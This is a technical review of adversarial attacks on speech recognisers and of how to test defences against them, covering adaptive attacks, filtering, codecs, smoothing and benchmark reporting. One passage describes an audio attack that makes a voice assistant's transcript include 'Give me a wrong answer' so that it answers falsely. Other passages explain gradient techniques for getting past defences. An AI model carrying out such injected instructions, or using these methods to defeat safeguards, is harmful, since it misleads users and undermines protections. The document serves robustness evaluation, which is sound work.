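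At two successes in 20, a typical attack fails, but that rate may be enough for an attacker, who can build a batch, test it and use only the best. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that simulating rooms of all kinds works better than simulating the real one. For attacks hidden in speech, the WER against the target was 42% with varied rooms and 65% with rooms like the laboratory. But each approach had six exact successes in total across attacks hidden in speech, music and birdsong.

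### Newer tests with loudspeakers

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) averaged over more than 700 simulated rooms at every step. The full attack, played from a portable speaker to a laptop, produced the exact target in 4 of 10 plays, with a WER of 9% against the target. Without the simulated rooms, it never succeeded, and the WER was 87%. All ten plays used the same audio file, so the result is weak evidence about other sentences or recordings.

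Unlike in Imperio, the attack succeeded more often with a masking penalty, at 40% compared with 0% without it. Protopopov calls this an unexpected benefit of masking, but longer optimisation could explain it just as well, because the search with the penalty ran for 11.5 hours and the one without it stopped after an hour. Listeners still heard the result as noise.

The success rates in *GhostPrefix* are far higher, averaging 91.5% for inserting a phrase and 89.5% for replacing the transcript. But in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was only 20 centimetres from the laptop for insertion and 10 centimetres for replacement. The direct sound is much stronger than the echoes at that range, so these results can't be compared with Imperio's at several metres. The indoor tests also used only two speech recordings per model, which may be why the rest of the transcript seemed to be affected less through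 the air than in the digital tests. In a car travelling at 40 to 50 miles per hour, insertion worked in 77% to 83% of plays and replacement in 73%.

The three studies also count success differently. Imperio counts attacks that could produce the exact sentence, while the two newer studies count individual plays. A tester should report both counts, along with the distance, volume and number of different recordings. For an untargeted attack, the tester also has to play the clean recording through the same equipment, because the room alone causes some errors.

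*GhostPrefix* also shows how altered transcripts can affect other software. In one demonstration, a user asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a nearby loudspeaker played the attack. The assistant's copy of Whisper added "Give me a wrong answer" to the question, and the assistant replied that the capital was Albuquerque. Zoom's transcription service, running during the same conversation, recorded only the real question. This is evidence that a sound built for one recogniser failed to transfer to another. The researchers take it as a sign that people wouldn't notice the attack, but it supports that conclusion less well.

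## Testing a speech recogniser that has a defence

A perturbation built for one recogniser often fails on another, and adding a defence changes the recogniser. If a tester builds attacks on the undefended model and then switches on the defence, the test measures whether those attacks transfer to the defended model. The error rate may fall because the defence works, or only because the perturbations were built for the undefended model.

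An adaptive attack treats the defence as part of the model. If f is the recogniser and g is the processing that the defence adds in front of it, the tester maximises

L(f(g(x + δ)), y)

instead of L(f(x + δ), y). Many defences block the gradient, for example by rounding values. The usual remedy, the straight-through method, runs the real defence but calculates the gradient as if g had left the audio unchanged. A smooth approximation of g often gives a better gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the tester averages the gradient over several draws.

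Perturbations built against a system and its defence together can fail when the defence is removed. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) attacked a system that checks a speaker's identity, together with a component that cleans the audio first. With the most stable version of that component, the perturbations stopped working when the component was removed.

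### A defence that passed its own adaptive tests

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposed detecting attacks by having the recogniser transcribe the whole recording and then only its first part, such as the first half. In normal speech, the second transcript should match the start of the first. A perturbation built for the whole recording usually breaks this match. The paper reported that this check resisted adaptive attacks, while four simple audio transformations did not.

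In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke this defence and 12 others, nearly all of which had already faced some form of adaptive test. Their attack on the speech defence altered the recording so that the recogniser would transcribe all of it as the target sentence and the first part as the start of that sentence. It fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median change needed in any sample rose only from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale of 65,536 steps.

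In the original results, the earlier attackers sometimes failed even though they had no limit on the size of the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker can always replace the recording with one of the target sentence, so a failure shows that the search was poor.

### Training on noisy speech

Noise-augmented training adds background noise, echoes or speed changes to the training recordings. It adds no preprocessing step before the recogniser, so an ordinary white-box attack on the trained model already accounts for the defence.

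Pizzi and colleagues compared four recogniser designs in 2024. They trained each on 100 hours of audiobooks in three ways: with unaltered speech, with speed changes of 5%, and with speed changes, background noise and echoes. They then ran up to 3,000 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack on 300 recordings per model. The table compares the models trained on unaltered speech with those trained on all three alterations.

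| Recogniser | WER in ordinary noise | Exact target sentence | Segmental SNR of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 18.5 → 18.3 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | 9.3 → 6.7 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | 19.4 → 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 28.9 → 27.6 dB |

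The table supports a weaker claim than Pizzi and colleagues' conclusion that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness and should be standard. Augmentation made the two recurrent models somewhat harder to attack, but the attack still produced the exact target on every recording with the other two models. The difference between the two recurrent models was also larger than the effect of augmentation on either one.

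The wav2vec results suggest that some of these differences are due to chance. Training with speed changes alone forced the attacker down to 14.1 dB, but adding noise and echoes brought the figure back up to 18.3 dB. Retraining each model several times would show how much the results vary.

### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary noise with perturbations computed during training. This takes a lot of computation for speech because each attack needs many steps. The test should use a stronger attack than the training did, with new perturbations computed on the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues found that if the training attack often fails to find damaging inputs, the model won't resist a better attack.

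*MIXPGD* (2023) shows how a weak test can mislead. A competing method, feature scattering, did well against the one-step attack but poorly against PGD. The paper's own method, which mixes two kinds of training loss, had a WER 4.1 points lower than PGD training under a 20-step attack. But the perturbation budget was only 0.00004. If samples run from −1 to 1, that is little more than one quantisation step of a 16-bit recording, so the result provides almost no evidence about perturbations of the sizes used elsewhere.

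*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) trained a recogniser together with a network that removes noise. In 500-step PGD attacks, the defence lowered the WER against what was said by 45 points on average and raised the WER against the attacker's sentence by 68. The WER on clean audio rose by only 1.2 points. According to the paper, some of these attacks were so loud that ordinary noise at the same level would also have done significant damage.

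### Filtering out inaudible sound

A recogniser could defend against noise hidden where people can't hear it by discarding those parts of the signal. Eisenhofer and colleagues did this with Kaldi, the open-source recogniser attacked in the Imperio study. Their system, Dompteur, removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, along with every component below the masking threshold. They can raise the threshold by Φ decibels to remove more. They also retrained the recogniser on filtered speech. They aimed to make attacks audible rather than impossible.

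First they ran an existing attack that hides its noise below the masking threshold. It never succeeded, because the filter removed the noise. If they had stopped there, the defence would have appeared perfect. Their adaptive attack passed the gradient through the filter and tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". They tried four step sizes and kept the quietest successful attack for each recording.

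| Version | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise not hidden | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

Removing only what people can't hear therefore stopped none of the attacks and forced them to be only slightly louder. Stronger filtering also removes audible speech, and the clean WER rose from 5.9% for ordinary Kaldi to 6.1% at Φ = 0 and 7.8% at Φ = 14.

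The zero in the last row probably reflects a failed search. The attack had no limit on noise, and Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an attacker without that limit can substitute a spoken command. Their gradient is also zero for every component that the filter removes, so the search never pushes a removed component back above the threshold. At Φ = 12, the two smaller step sizes never worked and the two larger ones worked once each, which suggests that the search was already working poorly. The higher noise levels at moderate Φ are better evidence that the defence makes attacks louder, although a stronger search might find quieter ones.

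In 2021, Pizarro and colleagues tested a similar defence that removes high frequencies and fast-changing parts of the signal from recordings of spoken digits. It raised the WER against the digits the attacker intended from 10% to 94%, and the WER on clean recordings from 0.8% to 2.2%. They left adaptive attacks to future work, so these figures don't show how strong the defence is.

### Compressing or rebuilding the audio

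Compressing a recording discards detail, which may include an adversarial perturbation. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this to detect attacks. It transcribes each recording before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. The paper's adaptive attack therefore had to produce the attacker's sentence in both transcripts.

The attack defeated detectors based on three simple transformations: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples, and filtering. It reduced detection to 50%, no better than guessing, with average peak changes of 92 to 342 steps on the 16-bit scale, compared with 81 steps to fool the recogniser without a detector.

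Two other transformations rebuild the sound from a compact description, either its energy in frequency bands or a model of the vocal tract. With changes of up to 500 steps, the detector still classified 95.5% and 86% of recordings correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50% only when the changes reached around 2,200 to 2,500 steps, which made them clearly audible. The straight-through method had failed completely on these two transformations, so the researchers wrote differentiable versions of them. They would have overestimated the defence if they had stopped at the straight-through method.

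*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) goes further and regenerates the recording. Its method, AudioPure, adds a little noise, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic audio. Under adaptive attacks, its robust accuracy was up to 20 points higher than that of earlier defences. But AudioPure was tested on classifying short spoken commands from a fixed list, and a full transcript gives an attacker many more outputs to aim for.

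### The codec study

A neural audio codec compresses speech with a trained network. Its encoder turns the sound into vectors, and the codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the error that still remains, and so on. A decoder then rebuilds the sound. Using fewer codebooks compresses the speech more.

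In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (March 2026), Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan tested three neural codecs, with 2 to 32 codebooks, in front of Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 base. They ran 100 steps of three untargeted attacks: PGD on the recogniser alone, an adaptive attack using the straight-through method with averaged gradients, and an adaptive attack designed for codebooks. They ran the first on 1,000 audiobook recordings and the other two on 500 of those. The table gives Whisper's WER for the first two attacks, with the neural codecs at about 4.5 kilobits per second.

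| Attack | Budget per sample | No defence | MP3 | Opus | Three neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, codec ignored | 0.001 | 38.5% | 19.6% | 19.2% | 8.9–11.1% |
| Straight-through | 0.005 | 76.8% (PGD) | 59.2% | 21.9% | 7.0–7.1% |
| Straight-through | 0.02 | 95.5% (PGD) | 107.5% | 55.1% | 16.1–24.7% |

In the first two rows, the straight-through attack did less damage to the neural codecs than PGD, even though it had five times the budget and, unlike PGD, took the codec into account. The worst-case WER can't fall as the budget grows, so at 0.005 it should be at least about 9% to 11%. The measured figure is only 7% because the search was too weak to find the worst case.

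The third attack replaces the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of entries, which has a useful gradient. The weights concentrate on the nearest entry as the attack proceeds, and the final score is measured on the real codec. This attack made far more progress and produced much higher error rates at low and medium numbers of codebooks.

Under PGD, a medium number of codebooks looked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation. Most of that advantage vanished under the codebook attack, which leaves users less reason to choose a medium number. Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for concentrating the weights in every setting, so a better-tuned attack might do more damage.

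The wav2vec results need more caution. Without any codec, PGD raised that model's WER to only 34% at the largest budget. In 2022, Olivier and Raj had made wav2vec 2.0 base transcribe every recording as a sentence they chose, probably with far less noise. The undefended baseline of 34% was therefore already too low.

### Why a majority vote fails on sentences

A smoothed classifier outputs the most common label across many noisy copies of an input, but transcripts rarely repeat exactly. Suppose a recogniser gets each word right in 80% of noisy copies, independently of the others. It would get a 20-word sentence completely right in only about 1% of copies, and the rest would contain many different mistakes. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj report that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts.

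They therefore vote word by word, using ROVER, a program from 1997 for combining the output of several recognisers. ROVER takes one transcript as a base and aligns the others with it one at a time, using the timing of each word and the fewest possible edits. It then keeps the most common candidate at each position, which may be no word at all. For example:

- turn off the chicken light
- turn of the kitchen light
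- turn off a kitchen light

All three transcripts differ, but the vote gives "turn off the kitchen light", which none of them contains.

Noisy copies tend to fail on the same difficult words. If their errors were independent, voting over 16 copies would fix nearly all of them. With noise of σ = 0.01, DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser, had a WER of 27% from a single copy. A majority vote over 100 whole transcripts left the WER at 27%, while ROVER with 16 copies lowered it to 20%.

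### What sequential smoothing achieved

Training DeepSpeech2 on noisy speech helped more. On the full test set of clean recordings, its WER was 9.7% without a defence. With noisy training and ROVER, it was 9% at σ = 0.01 and 12% at σ = 0.02. The defence reduced accuracy more for a Transformer that the researchers did not retrain. Even with a filter to remove some of the added noise, its WER rose from 5.7% to 8.1% at σ = 0.01 and 15% at σ = 0.02.

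They attacked the first 100 test recordings with 50-step PGD and with the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, averaging the gradient over 16 noisy copies. The table shows results for DeepSpeech2 at σ = 0.02, with each recording's WER capped at 100%.

| Version | Clean WER | PGD at 35 dB | PGD at 30 dB | PGD at 20 dB | SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 27 dB |
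| Noisy training only | 13% | 46% | 63% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Noisy training, one noisy copy | 19% | 35% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Noisy training, ROVER over 16 copies | 14% | 34% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |

A targeted attack on the full defence needed about 80 times as much noise energy. The last two rows show almost identical results under attack, so the protection comes from the training and the added noise. The vote mainly recovers accuracy on clean speech.

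Untargeted PGD at 35 dB raised the WER of the model with the strongest defence from 14% to 34%. Olivier and Raj later called 35 dB roughly imperceptible, so for untargeted attacks the table doesn't support the abstract's description of the defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise.

They also ran PGD without averaging the gradient, which lowered the WER by 5 points at 35 dB and by 4 at 20 dB. That attack apparently still computed its gradient through the noisy model, so the comparison shows how much averaging helps, but not how misleading a test that ignored the defence would be.

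### What smoothing proves about a transcript

Olivier and Raj also derived a certificate. As with acceptance regions for numerical predictions, it turns the output into a pass or fail. A noisy transcript passes if its WER against a chosen sentence is below k. If a share p of noisy transcripts pass, and p is above one half, more than half will still pass after any perturbation within the L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the same radius as for a classifier. Here Φ is the bell-curve function, not Dompteur's margin. The chosen sentence is the model's own voted transcript, so the certificate guarantees stability, not accuracy. It also applies only to the individual noisy transcripts and does not prove that ROVER's combination of them stays within k.

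They did not compute any certificates, because each sentence would need tens of thousands of runs. The certified radii would have been tiny anyway. The lighter noise usually gave an SNR of 10 to 14 dB, so a ten-second recording would have an L2 length of about 1,600σ. Even with p = 0.99, R is only 2.3σ. A perturbation of that size has an SNR of about 57 dB and less than a hundredth of the energy of an attack at 35 dB.

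*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) adds that a certificate covers only the kind of data that received the noise. A certified radius may apply to changes in the waveform or to changes in features computed from it, so a report has to state which.

### Changes made in a speech-feature space

Most of these defences target noise added to a waveform. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) instead tests an attack that alters speech features and regenerates speech from them. The attack may change the features by at most 10% of their overall length. The attacker has full access to the public Whisper-small but none to the defended model under test.

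Every attack was built on the undefended Whisper-small, and the same audio was then played to defended versions. The muting sound makes Whisper end its transcript immediately, and VMI-FGSM is a gradient attack designed to transfer between models. The table gives word error rates (WERs) on English audiobooks.

| Attack | Undefended | Four adversarially trained versions | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
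| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 8.4% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 6.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.4% |
| Feature changes | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 70.9% |

The PGD row shows only that perturbations built for the original model stop working after retraining, not that adversarial training stops PGD. The muting sound's failure here is unsurprising, since it doesn't transfer between sizes of Whisper either. PGD computed on the defended models could do much more damage, and VMI-FGSM already did much more than PGD with the same limited access.

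The feature result is stronger evidence because the attack succeeded, causing an error rate of about 70% even though the attacker never used the defended models. How to interpret that rate depends on two checks.

The first question is whether turning speech into features and back causes errors by itself. If it did, the result would show that the recognisers handle resynthesised speech badly even without an attack. Liao and colleagues report no test with unaltered features. The closest is a run without the part of the loss that causes transcription errors, which gave a WER of 6.6%, compared with 4.8% for the original recordings. Resynthesis therefore explains little of the 75% on the undefended model. The paper reports no such figure for the defended models. They might handle resynthesised speech less well, although it would be surprising if that explained most of the 71%.

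The second check is whether people still hear the same words. If the attack had changed the words, the recogniser would be right to produce a different transcript. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with a WER of 5.5% and judged the attacked and original recordings indistinguishable in 86% of pairs. This suggests that most of the words were still recognisable. But the paper doesn't give a human error rate for the clean recordings or state whether the transcribers had already heard the originals.

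Liao and colleagues included a suitable control in a test with a loudspeaker and smartphones by playing and re-recording clean speech as well as attacked speech. The WER was 7.5% for clean speech and 78.2% for attacked speech, so the equipment did not cause the high error rate.

Their Chinese results appear to contain a mistake. With AudioPure, the character error rate was 27.7% for clean speech but only 6.0% with the muting sound. Adding that sound should not remove most of the errors, so that column needs rechecking.

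### Attackers with less access

Defenders often reply that adaptive white-box tests are unrealistic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers can't obtain the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. Eisenhofer and colleagues make a milder version of this argument for speech recognition. They gave their attacker the full model, perfect playback and an easy target sentence, so they expect lighter filtering might be enough in a real room.

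The reply has some merit, because a defence that makes an attack louder, slower or less reliable may be worth having, and the Imperio study's attacks in real rooms mostly failed. But the argument about network data applies only partly to speech. Network data must obey strict rules that limit what an attacker can change, while anyone near a microphone can play a sound. Many products also use public recognisers such as Whisper, and Eisenhofer and colleagues note that attackers have built working copies of models they could only query.

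A tester who wants to claim that a defence protects against outsiders should state what those outsiders can and can't do, then use the best attack available within those limits. In the Whisper-small study, neither PGD nor the feature attack required access to the defended model. PGD left the WER below 10%, while the feature attack raised it to about 70%.

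## Comparing speech recognisers and reporting the result

Anyone choosing between recognisers needs results from the same recordings, perturbation limits and attacks, but separate studies rarely share these. The Open ASR Leaderboard compares the accuracy of 86 systems on twelve datasets but offers no such comparison of robustness. According to *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), none of its tracks degrades the speech in a controlled way. Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues, includes both controlled degradation and attacks.

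### How Speech Robust Bench scores a model

The benchmark has 114 perturbations, including background noise, echoes, filters and changes in speed or pitch. It applies them to English audiobooks, English TED talks and Spanish audiobooks. It also uses real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties.

Two of the perturbations are attacks, one that runs PGD on each recording separately and one that uses a universal perturbation. Both use SNR limits of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, and the score is the WER increase averaged over the four limits. An average of 50 points could therefore mean an increase of 50 at every limit, or no increase at 40 and 30 dB and 100 at 20 and 10 dB.

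For ordinary conditions, the benchmark divides the WER increase by an estimate of how much the perturbation degrades the sound:

normalised score = WER increase / estimated difficulty

The estimate is the average of two quality scores, PESQ and DNSMOS, on a common scale, where both are available. Dividing by it makes errors in mild conditions count for more. Judging by the published scores, the divisor is about 1 for the loudest white noise and 0.29 for accented Spanish, so a 10-point increase in error rate counts as 10 for the noise and 34 for the accents.

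The quality scores can be inaccurate measures of difficulty. PESQ gives the same degradation score, 86, to speech slowed by an eighth and speech with equally loud white noise, while DNSMOS gives 18 to the slowed speech and 117 to the noisy speech. Most listeners would probably follow the slowed speech easily, so the PESQ half of the estimate overstates its difficulty and gives too little weight to errors that users would find hard to accept.

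Shah and colleagues do not divide the attack scores by difficulty because each model gets its own perturbations. Suppose an attack raises the WER of two models by 60 points, but the perturbations built for one of them happen to sound worse, with a difficulty of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Division would give scores of 100 and 120, and the model with the harder perturbations would look more robust only because of their difficulty score. The shared SNR limits already make the attacks roughly comparable.

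### One category can dominate the average

Accented Spanish raised Canary-1B's WER by 205 points, which gave a score of 700 after division. The model's other six Spanish scores ranged from 7.6 to 36.3. Its average across all seven was 120.3, the worst of the six Spanish models in the main results, but would have been 23.7, the second best, without the accent score.

Division made the problem worse, but 205 would have dominated the average without it. A WER above 200% means that Canary inserted more than one word for every word spoken, so long loops or invented passages in some transcripts may explain much of the score. A comparison should give the score for each category and check any extreme value against the transcripts. The median of Canary's seven scores, 28.6, describes its usual performance better than the average, but doesn't show the failure on accents.

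### The reversal under attack

The December 2024 version of the benchmark ranks models very differently under attack than in ordinary conditions. The table gives results for seven English recognisers. The attack columns show increases in WER, in points, and the ordinary column shows normalised scores, so readers can compare only the rankings across columns.

| Recogniser | Design | Ordinary conditions | Per-recording attack | Universal attack |
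|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | Encoder-decoder | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | Transducer | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary-1B | Encoder-decoder | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | Encoder-decoder | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time and Whisper large-v2 was tenth, but on this benchmark Whisper came first in ordinary conditions and Canary fifth. Wav2vec 2.0 large did worst of these models in ordinary conditions but had the smallest WER increase under the per-recording attack. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models most robust to ordinary perturbations are mediocre against attacks. Results under the universal attack don't fit that pattern, because wav2vec 2.0 large had the largest WER increase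 there.

The results for each set of recordings weaken the conclusion further:

| Recogniser | Audiobooks: clean WER | Increase under attack | TED talks: clean WER | Increase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 43.6 | 12.0% | 63.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | 44.3 | 16.5% | 17.9 |

The two models are nearly tied on audiobooks, where Whisper large-v2 has the smallest increase of any model with a published result. Their ranking reverses only because of the TED talks, a test set with 16 speakers. Canary's 61.7 covers only the audiobooks, so it is comparable with Whisper's 43.6, not its 53.6.

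Six wav2vec and HuBERT models fine-tuned on audiobooks had increases of only 14 to 24 points on the talks, while two other CTC models, MMS and DeepSpeech, had increases of 53 and 52. It seems more likely that the search failed on the six models than that they are robust. It could have failed because the talks' transcripts use different letters from those the models can output, such as lower case instead of capitals, although the paper gives no direct evidence of such a mismatch.

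The increase for wav2vec 2.0 large is probably too low, even on audiobooks. Olivier and Raj made a large wav2vec 2.0 model output chosen sentences every time at an average SNR of 32 dB. If the same is possible here, its WER should be close to 100% at the limits of 30, 20 and 10 dB, and the average increase over all four limits should be around 70 points or more. Shah and colleagues don't give the number of steps or restarts for their PGD attack, so readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

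### Do CTC models resist attacks better?

Shah and colleagues grouped models by design and found that WER increased least under attack for CTC models. Olivier and Raj, who also used PGD, had earlier found encoder-decoders harder to attack than CTC models.

Different models and training data explain much of this disagreement. The CTC group in the benchmark consists mostly of wav2vec and HuBERT models, including the six with suspiciously low scores on the TED talks. The two large Parakeet models, which are from the same family, differ by only 2 points under the per-recording attack, with the CTC version slightly worse. Olivier and Raj made a cleaner comparison by testing two encoders, each in one version with CTC output and another with a decoder on top, all trained on the same audiobooks.

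Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, also controlled for the encoder and the data. They fine-tuned one pretrained model with a CTC output, a decoder, or both, and ran targeted PGD for up to 2,000 steps. The table shows WER against the attacker's sentence, so higher values mean the model resisted the attack better. The last column is for a model trained with both outputs in equal proportion but transcribing with only its decoder.

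| PGD steps | CTC only | Decoder only | Trained with both, decoder used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 15.2% | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| 2,000 | 7.1% | 49.8% | 63.3% |

At 500 steps the decoder looks almost immune, but by 2,000 the attacker gets about half the words right, and their error rate is still falling. A longer attack narrows the gap between the decoder and the CTC output, but the CTC output is much weaker at every step count. When the jointly trained model combined its two outputs to transcribe, the attacker's error rate at 2,000 steps dropped from 63.3% to 20.4%. Das and Chau suggest that CTC concentrates its predictions in sharp peaks, which lets an attacker create overconfident ones.

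The ranking of recognisers changes when one sound has to work on every recording. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a CTC model, a transducer and an encoder-decoder with the same encoder design and data. They then fitted four-second sounds with almost no limit on loudness. A sound meant to produce the transcript "thank you" worked on about 99% of recordings with the encoder-decoder, 2% to 3% with the transducer and none with the CTC model. When the goal was to cause any error, the CTC model did worst, with a WER of 106% on the easier test set. The transducer's WER was 88% and the encoder-decoder's was 76%.

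The length of the universal sound probably explains why CTC was the weakest in one targeted test and the strongest in the other. The PGD attack could change the whole recording, but the universal sound changed only the first four seconds, and a CTC model still transcribes the rest.

Unhelpful gradients may account for part of the encoder-decoders' advantage under PGD, as Olivier and Raj suspected. Pizzi and colleagues found that the search was much easier on some encoder-decoders than on others. The Carlini-Wagner attack took an average of 19 steps to first produce its target on a Transformer, but 107 and 454 steps on two recurrent encoder-decoders. It took 155 steps on their wav2vec model with CTC.

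An uncapped WER can also favour CTC models, because they output at most one token per frame, while a decoder stuck in a loop can keep inserting words until it reaches its length limit.

In a decisive experiment, a researcher would train one encoder, freeze it, and fit a CTC output, a transducer and an attention decoder to it using the same data. Freezing the encoder matters because Das and Chau's decoder became harder to attack when they trained it alongside CTC. The researcher would repeat the training from several random starts and attack each model until more steps and restarts no longer strengthened the attack. The researcher would then play every perturbation built for one model to the other two, and score each model by its worst result.

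If perturbations built on the CTC output fool the attention decoder where attacks using its own gradients failed, the decoder only seemed robust because the earlier search missed perturbations that work. If the decoder still makes fewer errors after all these tests, with each recording's WER capped, its design is probably the reason. The experiment should use at least two sets of recordings, because the TED talks changed the benchmark's ranking so much.

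### Recognisers tested in 2026

Newer benchmarks mostly test ordinary conditions. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* introduces TurkSpeak Bench, which tests recognisers on 100 Turkish recordings under twenty combinations of noise and compression. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers on British accents. The recognisers' average WER rose from 6.0% on clean speech to 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 28.6% with several problems combined. A version of Qwen3-ASR was the most robust. Neither set of conditions includes an adversarial attack.

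In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) come closest to a current comparison of recognisers under attack. They built perturbations using HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and two other speech representations, then tested them on recognisers whose gradients they didn't use. The table shows WER on 200 English recordings from many speakers. iFlytek, Doubao and GPT-4o-mini-transcribe are commercial services.

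| Recogniser | Clean | White noise, 15 dB | Transferred attack, 18 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.0% | 1.7% | 37.4% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.0% | 2.1% | 63.8% |
| Doubao | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% |
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% |
| VibeVoice | 1.4% | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% |
| FireRed-ASR | 5.9% | 11.0% | 65.4% |

The attack was slightly quieter than the white noise but raised every recogniser's WER far more. The rankings under noise and under attack partly agree. Qwen3-ASR and Doubao did well in both tests, while GPT-4o-mini-transcribe had the second-highest WER in noise but the third-lowest under attack.

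This ranking doesn't show which recogniser has the worst weaknesses. A recogniser could do well only because it represents speech differently from the models used to build the attack. Testers could attack the four open models (Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR, VibeVoice and FireRed-ASR) with full access, which might change their order.

### A reporting sheet for one recogniser

A one-page sheet shows readers what a robustness figure covers. The example below uses Olivier and Raj's tests of multilingual Whisper medium, because they published more of their settings than most. The last column lists what a tester would need to add today.

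| Item | Published setting or result | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whisper medium, 769 million parameters, beam size 5 | Numerical precision and text normalisation |
| Threat model | Full access to the weights; the attacker edits the audio file | Whether the attacker must avoid being heard |
| Budget | L2: SNR of 35 or 40 dB. L-infinity: 0.005 or 0.0015 per sample, averaging about 38 and 49 dB | Segmental SNR and its lowest frames |
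| Audibility | Called near-imperceptible, based on SNR | Listening comparisons and human transcripts |
| Untargeted attack | PGD, 200 steps; for L2, each a tenth of the budget | Restarts, other losses, WER plotted against steps |
| Targeted attack | Carlini-Wagner, 2,000 steps, one target sentence | More targets of different lengths |
| Recordings | 75 audiobook clips; 17 for the targeted attack | Number of speakers |
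| Clean WER | 1.5% | Interval over speakers |
| WER under L2 attack | 49.5% at 35 dB; 38.9% at 40 dB | Interval over speakers |
| WER under L-infinity attack | 63.3% at about 38 dB; 49.3% at about 49 dB | Interval over speakers |
| Ordinary noise | 36.5% with white noise at 0 dB | White noise at the attack's SNRs |
| Targeted success | 11 of 17, at an average of 29.5 dB | More recordings: the 95% interval is about 38% to 86% |
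| Language detection | One universal sound at about 40 dB added 20 to 40 points to the WER in seven languages | Results with the language fixed in advance |
| Failures by type | None given | Insertions, deletions, substitutions, loops, empty transcripts |
| Not tested | Playback through a loudspeaker | Universal attacks on the transcript itself; attacks on the decoder in other languages |

The PGD results show that the L2 search was weak. The L-infinity attack produced a WER of 49.3% at an average SNR of about 49 dB. The L2 attack at 40 dB produced only 38.9%, although its limit allowed about eight times as much noise energy. SNRs vary around the average under an L-infinity limit, but most of the L-infinity perturbations should also fit within the L2 limit. The sheet's headline should therefore be a worst-case WER of at least about 49% at 40 dB and 63% at 35 dB.

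The intervals should reflect the number of speakers because one person's recordings tend to succeed or fail together. If each speaker has m recordings and their errors have a correlation of r, treating the recordings as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (m − 1) · r)

The TED test set has 1,155 recordings from 16 speakers, or about 72 each. If results for the same speaker had a correlation of only 0.1, the correct confidence interval would be almost three times as wide as one that treats the recordings as independent. To calculate it, the tester resamples whole speakers instead of single recordings. When comparing two recognisers, the tester should use the same resamples for both and record the difference between their results each time.

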